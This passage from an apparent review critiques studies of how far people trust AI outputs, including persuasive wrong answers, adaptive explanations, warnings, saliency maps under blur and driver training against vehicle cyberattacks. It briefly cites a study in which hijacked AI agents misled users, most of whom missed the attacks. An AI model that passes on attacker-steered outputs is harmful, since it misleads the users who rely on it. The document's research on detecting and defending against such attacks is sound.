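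Fan and colleagues conclude that most people base their trust on the explanation and not on the facts or the AI. But the paper's sample question asks participants how much they trust "the AI-generated explanation", so it is unsurprising that most named the explanation as their reason. Participants also never had to act on an answer, so the experiment measured reported trust but not reliance.

### Whether persuasion made the difference

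The experiment can't show how much the persuasive writing contributed to the ratings, because the paper reports no comparison group that saw wrong answers with a neutral explanation or with none. With a plain explanation, people might have rated the wrong answers the same 4.4, or a full point lower.

The researchers varied each explanation's reasoning, evidence, tone and format, and each of these four features had a plain version. So they may already have the data to compare wrong answers whose explanations were plain in all four features with the other wrong answers. They would still need a new experiment to include a group that saw no explanations.

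In comparisons between styles, explanations that cited sources or statistics tended to earn more trust, while flattery and displays of empathy generally did worse than a neutral tone. An obvious effort to win people over may therefore backfire. The paper's ranking of complete combinations is less reliable than these comparisons, because with dozens of combinations a few will score high by chance.

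The difficulty of the question had a clearer effect. On questions that a language model had graded as easy, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On questions graded as hard, it averaged 4.73 for wrong answers and 4.53 for right ones, so people trusted the wrong answers slightly more. This fits the earlier finding that people lose trust mainly when they can see an error, and it suggests that a persuasive explanation is most dangerous on the questions where users most need help.

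The gap also varied by subject. It was +0.51 in business and +0.34 in biology and medicine, but −1.03 in mathematics and logic and −1.29 in politics and history. The paper attributes the positive gaps to "fact-driven" subjects, where citations and statistics sound authoritative. But history is full of facts too, so perhaps participants knew more about history than about medicine.

### How trust changed during the experiment

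A wrong answer had almost no effect on trust in the next answer. Trust ratings were 0.37 points higher when the current answer was right, but whether the previous answer was right made a difference of only 0.01 points. Over the session, trust fell by about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over 40 questions. That decline was statistically significant, but tiredness or boredom may have contributed to it, since the session took about 45 minutes.

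Fan and colleagues report much larger changes after streaks of attacks or harmless answers. The next trust rating averaged 4.1 after one detected attack and nearly 2 after ten in a row. After runs of harmless answers, it rose from 4.2 to above 5.8. They conclude that repeated detection reduces trust and that good experiences restore it.

These figures don't support that conclusion, because the researchers counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, so they were in effect using people's low ratings to predict more low ratings. Suppose one participant in ten gives a 2 on 80% of the questions, everyone else gives a 2 on 20% of them, and all other ratings are 5. Nobody's trust changes, but the average next rating is 3.8 after one low rating and 2.6 after ten in a row, because almost all streaks that long come from the participants who usually give a 2.

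The harmless streaks have the same problem. If 10 of the 40 answers are right and the order is random, the chance of a participant seeing all 10 in a row is about 1 in 27 million. The long streaks must therefore be runs of high ratings, which people could also give to wrong answers. To test whether right answers restore trust, researchers would have to deliberately show them in a row.

General trust in AI barely changed either. Over the session, about 10.1% of participants went from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and 10.9% went from "neutral" to "somewhat trust". The paper describes those who gained trust as the smaller group, but between these two categories they were slightly the larger one. The same authors' 2025 theory describes a feedback loop in which users abandon a system after seeing it fail. These results don't refute that theory, because people who find a wrong answer convincing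 don't notice that the system has failed.

### Who was most vulnerable

Fan and colleagues list people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, but they also report that the wrong answers reduced trust most among those who strongly trusted AI. Their figures show how they reached both claims.

| Attitude to AI at the start | Number of ratings | Trust, wrong answers | Trust, right answers | Gap |
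|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly trust | 185 | 4.61 | 5.78 | −1.17 |
| Somewhat trust | 3,168 | 4.80 | 5.12 | −0.32 |
| Neutral | 2,606 | 4.33 | 4.67 | −0.34 |
| Somewhat distrust | 1,409 | 3.86 | 4.40 | −0.54 |
| Strongly distrust | 171 | 3.65 | 3.60 | +0.05 |

The first claim is about how much people trusted wrong answers, and the second is about how well they told wrong answers from right ones. People who somewhat trusted AI rated wrong answers almost a point higher than people who somewhat distrusted it, so they would be easier for an attacker to mislead. But they also rated right answers 0.72 points higher. Most of the difference therefore comes from a general willingness to trust, with only a little due to a weaker ability to spot errors.

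In the paper's own figures, people who strongly trusted AI distinguished right from wrong answers better than any other group, and they trusted the wrong ones less than people who only somewhat trusted AI. This contradicts the paper's claim that they trusted wrong answers more than the other groups did. Neither result means much, though, because the group's 185 ratings, at 40 per person, come from only about five people. The test behind the group's very small p-value (about 0.0001) treats those ratings as if they were independent.

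## Choosing what to show users, and when

In an example with invented figures, attackers have tampered with 10 of the 1,000 cases that an AI system handles. The AI gets those 10 wrong and the other 990 right, while a person working alone gets 80% of all cases right. A user who always follows the AI makes 990 right decisions. Another user, who has just seen a demonstration of an attack, ignores the AI on a random half of the cases. That user gets 495 right by following the AI and 400 right alone, so the demonstration has reduced their right decisions by 95, to 895.

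If attackers alter a share $a$ of the cases and the user ignores the AI on a random share $d$, the share of right decisions is

$$R = (1-d)(1-a) + 0.8\,d = (1-a) + d\,(a-0.2)$$

The last term is negative whenever $a$ is below 0.2, so general distrust has a net benefit only if attackers have altered more than 20% of the cases.

This calculation assumes that the AI errs on every attacked case and no others, that attacks don't make cases harder for people, that users can't tell which cases are attacked, and that all mistakes are equally bad. Different assumptions can change the threshold substantially. If accepting an attacked output is 20 times as bad as any other mistake, trusting and distrusting the AI are equally good when 1% of cases are attacked, which is the rate in the example. The threshold also depends on how good people are at the task. A driver who reads 99.5% of stop signs correctly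 should ignore the car's readings once attackers alter more than 0.5% of the signs.

The 20% threshold also applies to any group of cases a user can pick out. Suppose a display makes 20 cases look suspicious, and 8 of them are attacked. A user who decides those 20 alone and follows the AI on the rest gets 16 + 978 = 994 right. If the display makes 50 cases look suspicious, again with 8 attacked, the total is 40 + 948 = 988, slightly worse than following the AI on every case. A designer who adds a demonstration, an explanation or a warning is assuming that it will make users distrust the AI on a small group of cases where it is unusually likely to be wrong.

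### Whether to demonstrate an attack

Users who don't know that attacks exist can't watch for them, and there is some evidence that bad experiences make people more alert. In Li and colleagues' study of hijacked agents, participants who had seen AI fail before, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed attacks more often than those who hadn't (9.5% against 5.0%, p = 0.011), though they still missed over 90% of them. But they may have been more attentive to begin with, and so more likely to have noticed past failures.

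Li and colleagues propose a "security flight simulator", in which users face simulated attacks and learn safely from their mistakes. Their platform could serve as one, but they did not bring participants back for a second round, so it's unclear whether practice would help people catch more attacks.

A demonstration can also make users distrust AI in general. After seeing a single example, one participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". We can't tell from one comment how common this reaction is.

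A better demonstration would probably show both where the system works and where it fails, for instance by pairing the altered stop sign that the car missed with a clean one that it recognized. Researchers could test this by showing some people both signs and others only the altered one, then counting how often each group overrides the car at clean signs.

### Whether to say how often attacks occur

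A demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not how common attacks are. On the figures above, a user who believes afterward that attackers alter 30% of cases should ignore the AI, and would then make 800 right decisions instead of 990. Telling users the true rate would correct this and takes almost no effort. But this recommendation is based on arithmetic alone, since the experiments on attacked systems don't report giving participants a rate.

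An average attack rate can also mislead. A rate of 1% could mean that every user faces 10 attacks in 1,000 cases, or that one user in 50 faces 500 and everyone else faces none. In the second situation, the targeted users should stop following the AI, but the published average would encourage them to continue. The rate also changes when attackers change their plans. Users would usually have to trust the company's figure without being able to check it, as they do with its statements about how it responded to an attack.

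Telling users which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong might be more useful than giving them one overall error rate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates descriptions of an AI's failure patterns from warnings about a particular output in its table of earlier experiments. One of those experiments gave people such descriptions in three domains and measured how many errors they detected and how appropriately they relied on the AI. These descriptions suit ordinary errors that follow a stable pattern, but attackers who know a description can look for weaknesses it doesn't mention.

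### Explaining only when trust is very low or very high

Recent experiments give little support to the simplest policy, which is to show an explanation with every output. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasons made people significantly more likely to follow wrong suggestions (p = 0.004), while highlighting within the text had no significant effect. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to rely on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong.

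Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried choosing the explanation based on the user's current trust. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its accuracy.

Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Some laypeople worked with a well-calibrated AI, whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, and others with an overconfident one. The doctors worked only with the well-calibrated AI.

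The researchers looked at cases where the user first disagreed with the AI, and calculated two error rates:

- Under-reliance is the share of correct AI answers that the user still rejected.
- Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the user switched to.

When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

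When trust was 4 or lower, the adaptive system added a supporting explanation, a few sentences in favor of the AI's answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation, which still supported the answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. The table compares these explanations with showing none. Its ranges cover results for doctors and for laypeople with each kind of AI.

| Explanation | When shown | Error it targets | Sum of the two error rates | Accuracy of final decisions |
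|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Trust of 0 to 4 | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Down 9–38% | Up 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation | Trust of 9 or 10 | Over-reliance down 10–23% | Down 19–36% | Up 8–20% |

Srinivasan and Thomason report that adapting to trust cuts inappropriate reliance by "up to 38%", the best result for supporting explanations. That figure covers only cases where the user's trust was low and the user and the AI disagreed. The largest gains came with the overconfident AI, which only laypeople used. The evidence also comes from few people. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated inappropriate reliance separately for each user with enough low-trust disagreements, most conditions had fewer than five users.

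The sum of under-reliance and over-reliance is also a questionable target, because an explanation can lower it and still lead users to make worse decisions under attack. In an invented example, an explanation lowers under-reliance from 60% to 30% and raises over-reliance from 20% to 35%, so the sum falls from 80% to 65%. In ordinary conditions, if the AI is right in 55 of 100 disagreements, the number of correct decisions rises from 58 to about 68. If attackers have made the AI wrong in 90 of the 100, the number falls from 76 to about 66.

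Low trust was also fairly reasonable in this study. The overconfident AI was right 64% of the time, and laypeople alone 67%. The well-calibrated AI was right 71% of the time, and the doctors 74%. Users still made better decisions with explanations at these moments, perhaps because a written argument gave them something to check.

Showing explanations at every step worked less well. Showing supporting explanations every time made the doctors less accurate and, among laypeople using the well-calibrated AI, increased under-reliance when trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people saw many misleading explanations and stopped believing any of them. Constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones, and highly trusting users of the overconfident AI did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanation.

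Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down, since users had to wait 15 seconds before deciding whenever a supporting explanation appeared. In a separate test with only laypeople and the well-calibrated AI, a forced 10-second pause after the AI's answer reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message before the answer saying the AI was "thinking" did not clearly help. Nobody tested a pause after the answer at low trust, so it's unclear how much of the benefit in that case came from the explanations themselves.

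The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1, in a test with two groups of 30 laypeople. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, so people still accepted about two in five of the wrong answers they had initially disagreed with.

None of these experiments involved an attack, and supporting explanations could be a bad choice after one. The researchers had a language model write a convincing case for each answer, whether or not it was correct. A user who has just seen the AI fail under attack will have low trust, so the system would show them arguments for its outputs just when they have most reason to doubt those outputs. An attacker who can also forge the explanation would gain even more. Counter-explanations and pauses look safer because they prompt a trusting user to reconsider, and the system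 doesn't have to detect the attack. However, they appear only when trust is high, so a wary user would not see them.

The system also needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from how the session had gone, and none reliably identified moments of low or high trust. A working version would therefore need users to keep rating their trust. That may be acceptable, since asking for ratings made little difference to people's decisions in the test, but it could become tedious in daily use.

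### Keeping maps sensible when pictures are poor

Saliency maps often go astray when a picture is blurred, badly lit or off-colour. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, trained networks to correct this:

1. They trained an ordinary network on clean pictures and recorded its Grad-CAM maps.
2. They made degraded copies of the pictures, for example by blurring them.
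3. They trained a second network on the degraded copies, both to give the right label and to produce the map that the ordinary network had produced for the clean picture.

In its basic form, the training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \omega\, L_{\text{map}}$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $L_{\text{map}}$ is the average squared difference between the two maps, and $\omega$ (omega) sets how much the map counts. The second network's labels also became more accurate on degraded pictures, so the better maps did not come at the expense of the predictions.

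Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim call a map faithful if it resembles the map for the clean picture. They acknowledge that the ordinary network's odd map of a blurred picture may be faithful in the usual sense, because the network really does respond to the wrong things.

In the main user study, 155 people saw clear, slightly blurred or heavily blurred pictures, each with a label and one kind of map, and judged how likely each of ten labels was. With slight blur, the error rate was 9.5% with the new maps and 18.2% with the ordinary network's maps. Each rate comes from roughly 120 answers. On a simple comparison, the gap is just under two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

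With heavy blur, the new maps did not improve people's decisions, but people still rated them as more helpful than the ordinary ones (0.60 versus −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3). Judging displays by ratings can therefore be misleading. One participant who could not make out a heavily blurred picture wrote, "I am flying a bit blind", and accepted the suggested label of a French horn.

The paper deals with blur and leaves adversarial noise, which it describes as a harder problem, to future work. The argument that maps protect users depends on an attack visibly changing the map. Robust maps could remove that warning, because a network that has learned to produce a normal-looking map from a damaged picture might do the same for an attacked one. The user is better off if the network also recovers the right label, but otherwise sees a wrong label with a reassuring explanation. A test under attack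 should therefore count how often people accept wrong labels with each kind of map.

### Whether warnings help

Viewers of the crash video most often asked for an alert, but a warning can also make people doubt correct outputs. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) tested warnings with a language model that answers from retrieved documents. Without a warning, people got 100% of answers right when the model had made nothing up, and 56% when its output had a high level of hallucination. With a standard warning, the figures were 97% and 69%.

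The loss of 3 points could easily be due to chance. If both differences are real, though, the warning reduces mistakes overall only when more than about 19% of outputs are highly hallucinated. At a rate of 1%, it would cause about 30 extra mistakes in 1,000 cases and prevent one.

People who saw warnings tailored to the output did better on hallucinated answers, and they also trusted the model more, by 0.67 points on a five-point scale. A system can give such a warning only if it can roughly locate the problem, which is hard during a successful attack. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a warning improved detection, but people still recognised only 32% of minor hallucinations and 57% of major ones. The warning also did not stop them from liking and sharing false content.

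Li and colleagues tested warnings under attack. Of the users who were shown only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong, and just 24% of users noticed the disclaimer itself. The share who noticed something wrong was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output looked suspicious. The paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, so it's hard to say how precise these figures are.

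The interrupting alert helped most where users could easily check the output. In a web search task, 50% of users noticed an attack with the alert, compared with 9.8% with the disclaimer. In a travel-planning task that required detailed checks, the shares were only 15% and 7.9%. Users who missed the attack despite the alert found the experience more pleasant than users who noticed it (4.59 against 3.96). This fits the finding that warnings often raised trust in the agent, which is dangerous when the agent is under attack.

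Every task in this study contained an attack, so there were no false alarms. In the opening example, suppose an alert catches 8 of the 10 attacked cases and the user ignores the AI whenever the alert appears. This helps only if more than a fifth of the alerts are genuine, so the alert must appear on fewer than 32 of the 990 unattacked cases, or about 3%. Users who respond by checking the output could tolerate more false alarms, if checking is quick and they don't tire of it.

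### Whether training helps drivers

Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, compared warnings with training in a driving simulator. They divided 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 into four groups, which received training, warnings, both or neither. Everyone completed a normal drive, then three drives with simulated cyberattacks. In the first, sirens sounded inside the car; in the second, warning lights came on; and in the third, the car repeatedly changed lanes by itself. The training, given before the first attack, took about 10 minutes and covered the dangers of such attacks and how to respond.

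Training alone multiplied the odds that a driver would pull over by about 6.6, and training with warnings multiplied them by about 52. If 20% of untrained drivers pulled over (an invented figure), about 62% would do so with training alone and about 93% with training and warnings. The direction of the effect is clear, but its exact size is unreliable because each group had only around eight drivers.

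Drivers looked at the warnings but did not necessarily act on them, perhaps partly because of the wording. During the sirens and warning lights, the message said only that comfort and convenience might suffer and that the driver might be distracted. Only the message about the lane changes told drivers to slow down and prepare to pull over. A fairer test would include an instruction in every warning.

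The training also included questions such as what to do if the car changed lanes by itself, which is what later happened. Real training would lack this advantage, because attackers won't usually follow the examples in a course. Researchers should therefore also test trained drivers on an attack the training never mentioned.

The study measured how drivers behaved when the car's systems were attacked. It did not measure trust or use adversarial examples. It also can't show whether training made drivers better at judging when to be cautious, because the only drive without an attack came before the training. Trained drivers pulled over more often whatever the attack did, and they might do the same for an ordinary engine light. A drive with a harmless fault after the training would show whether they had learned to recognise an attack or only to stop whenever the car did something unexpected.
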